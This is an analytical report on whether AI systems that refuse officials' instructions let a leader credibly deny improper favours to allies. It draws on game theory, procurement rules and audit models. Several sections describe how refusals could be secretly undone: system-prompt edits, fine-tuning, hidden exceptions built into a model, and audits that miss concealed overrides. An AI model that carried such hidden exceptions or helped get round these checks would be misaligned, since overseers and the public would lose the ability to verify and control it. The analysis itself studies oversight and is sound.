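# AI that can refuse officials as a leader's excuse to allies: when "my hands are tied" is believable

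## The excuse and the three things it needs

People who help a politician into office often expect favours in return. An ally, in this report, is someone who expects such favours and whose support the leader needs. Some favours are ordinary politics, such as a meeting, and others are illegal or improper, such as a job for a relative, an end to a tax inspection or a public contract. A leader who does not want to grant such a favour can refuse outright or use a tied-hands excuse, claiming that something outside the leader's control makes it impossible. Leaders have long used laws, courts and auditors as excuses. Governments now use AI for some of their work, and some AI systems, called refusal-capable AI, decline certain instructions even from authorised officials. A leader could point to the AI instead, but whether that helps depends mostly on whether the ally believes the excuse.

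Suppose a construction magnate paid for the campaign of a minister of public works. Her ministry is about to award a road repair contract, and it uses an AI system that scores the bids against published criteria and drafts the award. The magnate's firm has bid well above the lowest offer, and he asks her to make sure it wins. She says that she would like to help, but that the AI refuses to raise a score without grounds in the bid, no matter who tells it to. (Albania's government has made a public version of this promise with an AI "minister" called Diella.) Should the magnate believe her?

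### Why a leader might want to be unable to say yes

If the minister refuses a backer who knows she could have agreed, he learns that his support is worth less to her than the trouble of helping him, and he may fund someone else at the next election. Every refusal by choice weakens her standing with the people she depends on. But he learns nothing about how much she values him from a refusal she could not avoid.

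The burden grows when many people ask. In 1890, the average US congressional district had about 250 postal workers and some 1,700 applications for their jobs (Johnson and Libecap 1994, *Replacing Political Patronage with Merit*). Even if every post had changed hands, more than four applications in five would have failed. James Garfield complained in 1870 that a third of legislators' working hours was hardly enough for such requests. A disappointed office seeker shot him in 1881, a few months into his presidency.

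A politician could not escape the problem by giving up patronage on his own, because rivals would have taken over the appointments and he would still have been blamed for bad service. Congress and the president had to limit themselves together, which they began to do with the Pendleton Act of 1883. Johnson and Libecap explain the reform mainly by the cost of managing a large patronage workforce and by voters' anger at its work, so it is only partial evidence that anyone wanted an excuse. But it does show politicians choosing to give up a power to grant favours. The minister may face a similar problem if hers is the only ministry with a strict AI, because the backer can take his next request to a colleague, who will get his gratitude instead.

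A bargainer can gain by making himself unable to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. But if the seller cannot see the bet, it is a "needless surrender of flexibility". Game theorists have since modelled how far an unseen commitment can bind. And if the seller can reach the third party, he can offer a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. For the minister, the third party is whoever can change the AI. A backer who learns that a software contractor could lift the refusal will want someone to talk to the contractor.

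Schelling also mentions an easier defence, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else." This works only if other people would hear of the concession, since a secret concession sets no precedent. A rigged tender is meant to stay secret, which is one reason a leader facing improper requests might want an obstacle that does not depend on reputation.

### Shifting blame and deterring requests

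An excuse of this kind could bring the minister two benefits, and they need different amounts of belief.

One use of the excuse is to shift blame. Suppose a contract has gone to a competitor of the minister's backer, and she tells him that the AI decided. For this to help her, he only has to find it plausible. She may have made the decision herself, in which case her claim is false delegation. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, and that this leads to scapegoating and "passing the buck". Weaver's later work for Brookings (2013) added mechanisms that trigger unpopular changes automatically at a later date. These are probably the closest earlier parallel to an AI that refuses, and Weaver judged that all such strategies have limits.

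The other benefit is deterrence, where the backer never asks because he knows that asking is useless. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the contract would earn him $2 million and that asking costs him the equivalent of $20,000 in effort, favours owed and risk of exposure. Asking is then worthwhile if he sees more than a 1% chance that the minister can get it done. A backer who is 90% sure that her hands are tied will still ask, though he will be less angry when she says no.

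"The AI won't do it" excuses the minister's refusal today, and if the backer and his friends come to believe it, they stop asking. But if a better-connected firm wins a rigged tender next year, the backer will conclude that the minister could have helped him and lied about it, which leaves her worse off than if she had refused him honestly.

### What the backer would have to know

For the excuse to deter requests, and not merely soften refusals, three conditions have to hold:

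- Visible refusals: the ally can see that the AI declines this kind of request, including when the leader or the leader's staff make it.
- Resistance to secret override: the leader has no hidden way to get the refused thing done after all. An override is any act that does this, by changing the AI, instructing it differently or going around it, and it is secret if the leader can use it without outsiders learning of it.
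- Outside checking: someone whom the leader does not control can verify both of the above.

Suppose the procurement AI is perfectly strict, but nobody outside the ministry has ever seen it refuse anything. The backer has only the minister's word, so he asks her to try. It would help a little if he watched an official type the instruction and saw the AI refuse it, but this would show only that the AI refuses that wording on that day.

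Suppose the ally has seen the refusal but also knows that the ministry's IT contractor can edit the AI's instructions in an afternoon. He will say that of course it refused in front of him. The demonstration has made things worse for the minister, because she is plainly choosing not to call the contractor. A hidden exception is behaviour built into the model that lifts its refusals for certain people or inputs and does not show in ordinary use, so it would be harder to spot than an edit.

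Finally, suppose the refusals are real and no secret override exists, but all the proof comes from officials the minister can dismiss. A minister who did have an override would show her backer the same documents, so he can't tell whether the excuse is true, and an honest minister is no more believable than a dishonest one.

A public override, which the minister cannot use without outsiders learning of it, weakens the excuse much less. Suppose she can overrule the AI only by a signed order that the ministry publishes the same day. She can then tell an ally, "I can't without putting my name next to yours in the newspapers", which is probably enough to refuse most improper favours. A public override also lets someone correct the AI when it is wrong.

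### How an AI comes to refuse, and who can change it

A refusal can come from the model's training, from its system prompt or from the terms on which the vendor supplies it.

In training, the developer rewards or corrects the model until it declines certain requests. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so every copy of the model has it. Removing it takes further training, known as fine-tuning, which requires the weights and some skill. The developer has both, and the ministry may too if it runs a model whose weights anyone can download.

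A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request, such as not to alter a score after the deadline. Whoever configures the system can rewrite these instructions in a minute, and an outsider would not see the change. Usage terms are an even weaker source of refusals. A contract that forbids some use gives the vendor grounds to add filters, watch for violations or end the service, but it does not make the model decline that use.

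Several organisations may share control. A US draft procurement rule of June 2026, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), distinguishes between the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that sets system prompts and guardrails, and the provider that delivers the finished product. The minister could put pressure on any of them.

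In drafting that rule, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, targeted some refusals and left others alone. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but added that this did not require retraining or any change to the weights. The law firm Baker Botts read the draft as aimed at the operational layer, such as system prompts. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, read the June revision as keeping the requirement, but pointed out that a contractor may have no way to make a model generate an output it refuses to produce. Refusals from training are therefore sturdier for the minister's purposes, because she cannot remove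 them by signing a contract.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. It still overrides vendors' commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), so a minister who bought AI under a clause like this could not credibly use the vendor's usage policy as an excuse. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that vendors must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that reduces guardrails, and that the government may suspend the model at any time. The notice goes to the minister's own side, not to her backer. The minister could also switch the AI off and give the tender to an obliging official.

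Whoever holds the weights, an AI can refuse a favour only if it recognises one. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, giving a personal view in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, uses the example of a tax agency staffed by AI. Each AI agent might be well aligned and still not know that an official had political reasons for choosing the person it must audit, because it lacks the context that a human employee picks up from the news. Similarly, the minister could write the tender so that only her backer's firm can score well, say by giving heavy weight to experience on one particular stretch of road. The AI would then apply the criteria faithfully and have nothing to refuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes the general point that people who design and procure AI systems have incentives to pick criteria that are strategically useful to them, and to resist transparency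 about it. A construction magnate will know this trick from tenders that involved no AI, so watching the AI refuse a crude request would not persuade him that a careful one must fail. An outside checker would have to examine the criteria as well as the model.

### Who has to believe it

The backer is probably the hardest person to convince. He knows the minister's staff, hears which other firms have done well, and would rather use a secret override than expose it. One story about a rival's success may persuade him more than a certificate from an auditor he has never met.

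Voters know less, and they may also want something else. In survey experiments for *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. A crisis differs from a refused favour, so the finding does not apply directly. Still, saying "the AI decided" could calm the backer but lose her votes if the winning firm's road falls apart.

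If a losing bidder sues, a court would instead ask for the reasons for the award. *Algorithmic Opacity* treats the explanation of government decisions as a core requirement of procedural due process, and an AI's refusal to make a different award doesn't explain why the winner won. But courts can often order a ministry to produce its logs and system prompts, so a judge may find a secret override that the backer could only suspect.

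A foreign lender that finances the road can make an audit a condition of the loan, and it can read the country's laws. In Schelling's example, a US president negotiates under a law that Congress will not meet in time to change, and foreign governments can see for themselves that the president's position is firm. A law requiring the ministry to use the AI might reassure the lender in the same way. It would do less to convince a backer who wonders whether the leader could have the AI changed by calling the IT contractor.

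### What others have proposed, and what nobody seems to have studied

The best-developed case for AI that refuses officials is meant to prevent coups rather than to give leaders an excuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. This would remove a check on power, which is people's reluctance to follow illegal orders. They propose that AI systems should refuse to assist coups. Developers would write this rule into model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave), train models to follow them, monitor whether they do, and put matching terms into government contracts. Two of their broader rules, that AI systems should not assist law-breaking and that government AI should not serve partisan interests, would apply to the road contract.

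They acknowledge that people inside AI companies could undo all this, and they regard senior executives as the most significant threat. Staff already use versions with few guardrails, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its spec. The remedies they propose include outside audits and a digital fingerprint of the weights, kept in several safe places, that would reveal tampering.

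Their aim throughout is to prevent power grabs, not to give leaders an excuse to use with allies. They offer leaders a "veil of ignorance" argument: someone who does not know whether a future coup would help or hurt them has good reason to want protection. They also expect many leaders to push instead for AI that obeys them. If the tied-hands excuse worked, it would give leaders a more everyday motive to accept refusals, one that holds even for a minister who is quite sure that nobody is planning a coup.

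There seems to be almost no literature on the excuse itself. Work on AI and responsibility is mostly about blame after the event. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), for example, describes how people can scapegoat a computer by treating its margin of error as a fact of nature when humans chose it. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) makes the graver charge that AI lets states blame civilian deaths on algorithmic "errors". Neither paper is about requests that people decide not to make, and apparently no one has tested whether allies would stop asking for favours because an AI refuses them.

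## Game theory: can a constraint bind if others cannot see it?

The minister and her backer play a game with two moves. He decides whether to ask for the road contract, and then she decides whether to give it to him. Once he has asked, she would rather rig the tender than lose his money. He knows this, so he asks. If he knew that she could not rig the tender, he would not ask, and she would be better off despite having one less option.

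### The power to bind oneself

The house buyer's bet in Schelling's essay works the same way. Schelling explained that the bet is convincing because it is easier to prove a truth than a falsehood. For example, a doctor can confirm that someone is ill, and an auditor can confirm that a firm is short of money. A negotiator who wants others to believe that he cannot concede should therefore make it true and show them the proof.

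Several of Schelling's examples are about people whom others might threaten or tempt. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer bargain over the ticket. Instructors at Yale could not change a grade once they had recorded it. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. This last example shows most clearly why the other side has to know about the constraint. The lock keeps the truck shut even without the sign, but a robber who has not read the sign will still threaten the driver.

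The tickets and the grades protect people only after a certain point. A student can still plead before the instructor submits the grade, and a construction magnate can still plead with the minister before her ministry sets the criteria for a tender.

Schelling saw two ways an agent could help a negotiator. The agent's instructions may be hard or impossible to change, as long as the other side can see this, or the agent may have incentives of its own. For example, a motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. Schelling also imagined firms whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI whose instructions the ministry wrote can help the minister only in the first way. An AI from a developer with thousands of other customers might also help in the second, if the developer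 would lose business by making exceptions for politicians.

The constraint need not be absolute. Schelling borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jeweller's plate glass window, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar. A public override protects the minister in much the same way.

A constraint can also be too strong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes AI agents as possible commitment devices, since they can act on more complicated conditions than a contract can spell out, but warns that such commitments may leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. If a bridge is about to fall and the AI will not release money without a three-month tender, the minister will want a way to override it, and the backer will want to know what else the override could be used for.

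### When the other side cannot read the instructions

A sign on a truck is easy to read, but a leader's backer would not normally see an AI's system prompt. Similarly, a buyer would not normally see the private contract between a firm's owner (the principal) and the manager who negotiates for the firm (the agent). In the 1990s, economists argued about whether a hidden contract of this kind could commit anybody.

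Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that, under certain assumptions, a constraint cannot bind if others cannot see it. It must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on) that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Hiring an agent then does not change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody could gain by changing only their own.

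If the backer cannot see the AI's instructions, his actions cannot depend on them. The minister will therefore choose the instructions that suit her best given what he will do. If he is going to ask, she wants instructions that let her say yes. He can work this out, so her claim to have chosen strict ones does not convince him.

But Katz also found that hidden contracts can work as commitments when the assumptions fail, as Katz expected they usually would. Terms that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then bind the agent as a side effect. For example, a firm might pay a sales manager a commission on profit margins only to keep him working hard, but a buyer who knows that firms pay this way will expect him to hold out for a high price.

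The negative result has another gap. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out, and theorists usually reject such equilibria in games where players move in turn. Hiring an agent can make such a threat credible. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a small example. One player proposes how to split $6 and can offer the other either $1 or $5. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays for himself will accept $1, so the proposer offers him $1.

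The responder can now hire an agent. A "tough" contract pays the agent for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, and a "weak" contract pays for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and receives $5, less the cost of the agent. If the proposer can see only that the responder has hired an agent, he may assume that any agent is weak, and then hiring one wastes money. Or he may assume that the agent is tough and make the high offer. The low offer earns him $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while the high offer earns him $1 from either. So he makes the low offer if he thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the agent is weak.

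Koçkesen and Ok find the second outcome more reasonable, as long as the agent is not too expensive. No one would pay for an agent who only does what the principal would have done for free, so hiring one is evidence of a tough contract. This argument is weaker for the minister, because a pliable AI is still worth buying if it reads bids faster than her staff do, so her backer learns little from the purchase alone. He might learn more if she also paid for something that only a strict system needs, such as having an outside body hold the weights.

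Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found situations in which hidden delegation helps, even when the players could have played the game themselves. The effect depends on whether the agent is given incentives or instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts. A very wide range of outcomes then becomes possible, including every Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than they could secure on their own.

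A hidden constraint can bind only if the other side expects it, and the theory does not determine whether they will. An experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) gives some reason to doubt that they will. Responders who delegated unobserved got less because proposers assumed their delegates were soft.

### Which assumptions fit an AI

An AI whose refusals come only from a system prompt that the ministry wrote is close to the agent in Katz's negative result. The minister does not have to pay or motivate it, and nothing in the arrangement leads it to depart from what she wants. Her hidden instructions should therefore give the backer no reason to change his behaviour.

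Refusals that an outside developer trained into the model fit Katz's positive result better. The developer added them for its own purposes, such as avoiding lawsuits, and they bind the minister as a side effect. Katz wrote about pay and risk rather than software, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the backer should find a refusal more believable when it exists for reasons unrelated to the minister's convenience.

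An AI with fixed instructions is delegation by instruction, one of Fershtman and Kalai's two types. Much of the rest of this literature concerns pay, so its results apply only loosely. The case also involves repetition, because a ministry awards many contracts and the backer sees who wins them. The minister can influence the chance of observation more than any other factor, by publishing the instructions or letting outsiders inspect the system.

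Koçkesen and Ok assume that the other side can see that an agent is in use, which also fits here, since governments tend to announce their AI projects. They also assume that nobody can change the contract once play has started, which is false for a system prompt.

### Changing the instructions after the request

That last assumption matters because a commitment of this kind works by threatening an action that would hurt the person making the threat. The minister, for example, would lose a backer. If the time comes to carry out the threat, she and whoever controls the AI's instructions may both prefer to change them. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) compares several versions of a small bargaining game. Commitment works when the contract is visible and fixed, and may or may not work when it is hidden and fixed. It fails when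 the parties can renegotiate without friction after the other side has moved, even if the original contract was public.

For the minister, this means publishing the system prompt is not enough. Her backer could read it all and still expect the IT contractor to edit it after he makes his request. The backer would need to see the instructions that apply on the day the AI scores the bids.

In some games, a lack of information can keep a commitment from being renegotiated away. Gerratana and Koçkesen study a case where the third party to the contract cannot observe what the other side did. When asked to accept new terms, he cannot tell whether circumstances have really changed or whether this is just an attempt to pay him less, so he refuses. This preserves the commitment in their bargaining game but not in their second example, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

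A developer abroad that is asked to lift a refusal is in a somewhat similar position to the third party in the model, since it can't easily tell whether the minister is fixing a fault or helping a friend. But the third party says no because he stands to lose money. A developer that is paid the same either way has no such motive unless it fears for its reputation, and a contractor in the minister's own building has even less reason to object.

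Parties can also announce a contract publicly and then renegotiate it in secret, which is probably the closest parallel in this literature to a published AI policy with a private amendment. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that Caillaud, Jullien and Picard found in 1995 that such a contract can keep some force, depending on how each side's best move changes with the other's.

### A blurred or expensive view

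So far the backer has either seen the constraint or not. In practice he might see it imperfectly, through an audit that misses things or a demonstration that covers a few cases. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slightly imperfect observation destroys the advantage of committing first. The reasoning is roughly that if the backer already expects a strict AI, he will blame any sign of leniency on a faulty reading and still not ask. The minister could then keep an override without changing what he does, and she will if she has any use for one. The backer can work that out too, so he should not have expected a strict AI in the first place.

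Bagwell's result looks too pessimistic. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that it depends on each player following one definite plan. If players can randomise, there is always an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the commitment is observed with only a small error. Experienced players in the laboratory also did not behave as Bagwell predicted, according to *Perfect versus imperfect observability*.

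*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a small amount to see what the first player did, the payoffs are the same as if he could not see it at all. A second player who is confident of what he will find won't pay to look, so the first player can do as she likes. Telling her backer that he may hire an expert to examine the AI would therefore not help the minister much. It would be better if someone whose job is to examine the AI did so on a schedule, whatever anyone expected, and the backer received the result free of charge.

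### A model of what the ally believes

How good would such a check have to be? The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Pressing the leader costs an ally 20, in effort and risk, and yields 100 if a secret override exists. If there is no override, he gets nothing. Let q be the chance, in the ally's view, that an override exists. Pressing is worth 100q − 20 to him, so he presses when q is above 0.2. (This is the same one in five as in the $6 game, because the ratio of stakes is the same.)

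Say he starts at q = 0.5, having no idea either way. An outside checker then examines the system. If there is an override, the check finds it with probability d, and if there is none, the check never raises a false alarm. Suppose the result is clean. This could have happened because no override exists, which had probability 0.5, or because one exists and the check missed it, which had probability 0.5 × (1 − d). The ally's new belief is the second of these as a share of the total:

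q = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If the check finds 60% of overrides (d = 0.6), the ally still thinks there is a 0.29 chance of an override, so he presses and the excuse fails. At d = 0.8 his belief drops to 0.17 and he does not press. The threshold is d = 0.75, so a check can find most overrides and still not change the ally's behaviour.

The required detection rate moves around a lot with the situation:

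| Situation | Ally presses if q is above | Share of overrides the check must find |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 75% |
| Suspicious ally, who starts at q = 0.8 | 0.20 | 94% |
| Favour worth 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Leader would use an override for this ally only half the time | 0.40 | 33% |
| Pressing costs 60 instead of 20 | 0.60 | No check needed |

So the excuse should work better against small favours than large ones, and better against distant acquaintances than the leader's closest friend. The last row suggests an easier approach that doesn't require anyone to inspect the AI. If the ministry logged and published every contact from a bidder, asking for a favour would be risky enough to deter an ally who only half believed the excuse.

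Two weaker checks can together be as effective as one good check. If two auditors each find 60% of overrides and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 16%, and two clean reports bring q down to 0.14. But if both use the same method and it can't detect a hidden exception, the second report adds nothing. A detection rate means little if the auditors measured it on overrides that nobody had tried to conceal. A leader who wants to keep an override will choose a kind that the check tends to miss, so d should be the detection rate for overrides concealed by someone who knows how the check works.

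Among other simplifications, the model treats the ally's starting belief as given, although a leader's refusal to allow any check should raise it. The model also assumes that the check never gives false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean system in ten, a clean result at d = 0.8 would still leave q at only 0.18, but one honest leader in ten would be accused of having a back door.

### Making an exception costly or making it impossible

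In international relations, "tying hands" has a narrower meaning than in the tied-hands excuse. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, used it for leaders who arrange to suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a public threat so that voters will punish them for backing down. The leader can still back down, but suffers for it. Fearon contrasted this with sinking costs, where a leader spends money up front, say by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so makes war more likely, and they never bluff with either signal. Fearon acknowledges that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

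Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these ideas to AI. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have no reason to attack first. They consider tying hands and also a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared act impossible or very difficult. One version is an AI that refuses to help with the act even if its operator asks. The minister who offers the excuse claims to be under a similar constraint.

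In their model, tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. If it is, both a well-meaning state and an aggressive one keep the promise. This would help the minister, because her backer would only have to judge whether the penalty is large enough, not whether she is honest.

Even a heavy penalty doesn't remove the need for a good check, because the minister pays it only if someone finds out. Suppose rigging the tender is worth $500,000 to her and exposure would cost her $2 million (again, the numbers are invented). With an even chance of exposure, she expects to lose $1 million, which is more than she would gain. If a secret override cuts the chance to one in ten, her expected loss falls to $200,000, and rigging pays.

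In Patell and Guest's model, spending money up front persuades nobody, because an aggressive state gains more from looking harmless than a harmless state does and so will pay at least as much to look that way. Koçkesen and Ok argue, by contrast, that hiring an agent is evidence of a tough contract. But a weak contract is useless in their example, whereas a minister with a secret override might profit from seeming strict, for reasons given in the next section. Her case looks closer to Patell and Guest's, so an expensive launch for the new AI should leave the backer unconvinced.

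Patell and Guest also discuss escrow, where a third party holds the promiser's assets and the promiser forfeits them by breaking the promise. A foreign lender could similarly hold back the last instalment of the road loan until the tenders are audited. This relies on a loss of money rather than on anyone's outrage. But the state could wait for the last instalment and then break its word, and Patell and Guest see the same difficulty with returning assets from escrow.

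A foreclosure guarantee avoids haggling over the size of a penalty, and it would completely reassure a rival who was confident of it. That confidence is hard to reach because developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An outsider must also establish that the known systems have the right tendencies, that nobody has since retrained them, and that there is no undisclosed second system. Patell and Guest imagine searches for secret data centres, but a minister could instead give the work to a civil servant with a spreadsheet, which would cost less to run and be much harder to rule out.

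Partial measures may still be useful. Patell and Guest suggest layering several of them, including public procedures for changing an AI's specification and an audit whenever anyone removes a guarantee. They argue that a rival who is unsure of American intentions may need only enough reassurance to decide that attacking isn't worthwhile. The ally in the model above likewise stops asking at 0.2 rather than zero.

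### When the leader's power or aims change later

A promise has to hold when breaking it becomes tempting, and by then the person who made it may be in a different position. Patell and Guest distinguish two versions of this problem. In one, the "power shift" problem, the state becomes so strong that the old penalties no longer matter to it. A minister might accept a strict AI while she leads a shaky coalition and fears a scandal in the newspapers. After a landslide, with her own appointee running the audit office, the same scandal would hurt her much less.

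In the "type shift" problem, a state's aims change because new people take office or the same people come to want different things. Patell and Guest give a simple threshold for this problem. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c the rival's loss from attacking first, and V the rival's loss if it holds back and the state then turns on it. The rival holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. This ratio has the same form as the ally's 20/100, although the rival fears that the promise will fail and the backer hopes that it will.

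The ally's belief that an override exists, q, would also rise in the months after a clean check. Suppose a good check, with d = 0.8, leaves q at 0.17. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody adds an override, q is still just under 0.2 after two months and reaches 0.22 after three. An annual audit would then deter him for about a sixth of the year.

A constraint may also last only until the AI is replaced. Patell and Guest worry that a restrained AI might help to build a successor without that restraint. They suggest, with many reservations, that each system could refuse to help unless its successor was guaranteed to have the same restraint. But a ministry is more likely to get a new model by signing a contract than by having its current AI help to build one. A minister may be truthful when she tells her backer that this year's AI cannot be persuaded, and he may believe her but decide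 to wait for the next model.

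## Theory: why a leader might keep a secret override

The minister wants the magnate to believe that she cannot rig a tender, but she may not want it to be true. Her best option seems at first to be an AI that refuses everyone she would like to refuse but makes exceptions for the two or three people whose support she must keep.

### Favours and staying in office

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out a theory of when favours keep a leader in power. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders provide public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods, which go only to chosen supporters. A government contract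 can be some of each, depending on whether officials put it out to bid or give it to a crony.

In their example, a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead offer each $100 in private goods, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, she can offer only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each.

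Suppose a strict AI makes private goods impossible. The leader with 100 supporters loses nothing, because she would have chosen the public good anyway. The leader with 10 can now give each supporter only $20, so a rival who promises to scrap the AI can outbid her.

Supporters normally have reason to doubt such a promise, because a new leader may drop them later. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With 10 places and a selectorate of 1,000, that is 1%, so supporters stay loyal even to a leader who gives them rather little. But they stay because they fear losing their private goods, and if the AI has already ended those, they risk much less by defecting.

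A leader with a narrow coalition therefore has the most to fear from a strict AI and the most reason to want a way around it. She is safer if the AI would also bind her successor, because then a rival could not offer favours either. The US Congress and president solved a similar problem when they limited patronage together.

A leader's needs may also change with time. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) extends the theory to leaders who learn only gradually which supporters they like and trust. New leaders have to reward their supporters well, because supporters know that many of them are likely to be replaced. Supporters who survive the reshuffles feel secure and stay loyal for smaller rewards. The longer leaders stay in office, the less they provide overall, and the larger the share made up of private goods such as opportunities for corruption. These effects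 are much smaller than that of coalition size, but they suggest that a minister who happily accepts a strict AI in her first year may want a way around it by her tenth.

AI could shrink the coalition by replacing a leader's human helpers, as Davidson of the Forethought report warns in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. She would then have fewer people to reward and fewer who might reveal how she did it.

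### Emergencies and mistakes

A minister who never grants improper favours could still want an override. The AI might reject the cheapest bid because it misread a decimal point on a scanned form. Or a flood might wash away a road when the published criteria don't cover urgent repairs.

Economists had the same difficulty writing rules for central banks. In the 1986 conference paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff pointed out that nobody can write a law that anticipates every shock, and that a vague clause for unforeseen events invites abuse. Even a clause that suspends the rule in wartime would require someone to decide what counts as a war. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a central bank with a 2% inflation target. The bank should depart from the target in a bank run or a natural disaster, but a government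 that allows those exceptions could also make one to help itself win the next election.

These are reasons for an override, but hardly for a secret one, since a published order would serve the same purpose. The minister might still hesitate to publish one, because a headline saying she overruled the AI to award a contract wouldn't show whether she had fixed a mistake or rewarded a friend. Lohmann argues that a mass electorate can punish a broken commitment severely but cannot follow a complicated justification. Specialists can follow one, but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank regularly missed its monetary targets, but it explained why to a small group of expert observers and its reputation did not suffer.

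An honest minister could therefore explain her override to the auditors and the losing bidders, who understand tenders, before the newspapers learn of it. If the contract involved military secrets, she could report to a closed parliamentary committee instead. In either case, someone outside her control would know about the override.

### The allies who would find out

The allies most worth rewarding are the ones who would learn that the excuse is false. If the magnate asks for the contract and gets it, he knows that the AI can be overridden. The minister could rig the tender and let him think he won fairly, but then he would not feel he owed her anything.

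Once an ally knows about the override, he can ask again, and the leader can no longer tell him that her hands are tied. He may also hint that he could tell the newspapers. He would probably lose the contract if the override were exposed, so he has a motive to keep quiet for as long as the favours continue. But the favours may stop, because leaders fall out with their allies, and a former ally has less to gain by keeping the override secret. Melnick and colleagues note that two of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet had gone by the end of 1959, and that Castro replaced four more in 1960.

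### How rarely the secret would have to leak

Like the earlier model of what the ally believes, which covered the ally's choice to press, the next model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It covers the leader's choice to keep an override.

Suppose an excuse that allies believe is worth 50 a year to the leader, because it spares her favours and quarrels. She values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, a discount factor of 0.9. An AI that truly binds her is then worth 50 + 45 + 40.5 + … = 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500.

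A secret override lets her grant two favours a year as well, each worth 10 to her. She therefore gains 70 a year for as long as nobody finds out. Each use leaks with probability p, and a leak ends all her gains from the following year, both from the excuse and from the favours. The secret survives a year with probability (1 − p)², so the value of the arrangement is:

V = 70 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p)²)

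| Chance that each use leaks | Chance that the secret survives a year | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 165 |
| 5% | 90% | 373 |
| 2.2% | 96% | about 500 |
| 1% | 98% | 594 |
| True constraint, no override | – | 500 |

Each favour brings her 10 now but risks an excuse worth 500 from next year, or 450 in today's terms, so she breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 2.2% per use (10/450). At that rate, with two uses a year, the secret would last more than 20 years on average. This seems optimistic for something that an IT contractor and several businesspeople know.

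A leader might gain from an override if she saves it for a very large favour or for the months before an election she expects to lose, because she can then accept a much higher risk of a leak. If she uses it for one favour a year worth 100, she can accept a leak risk of 22%. If she expects to lose office soon, a leak would do her less harm. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true constraint is worth only 100, and the break-even leak risk for the original two favours rises to more than 22%.

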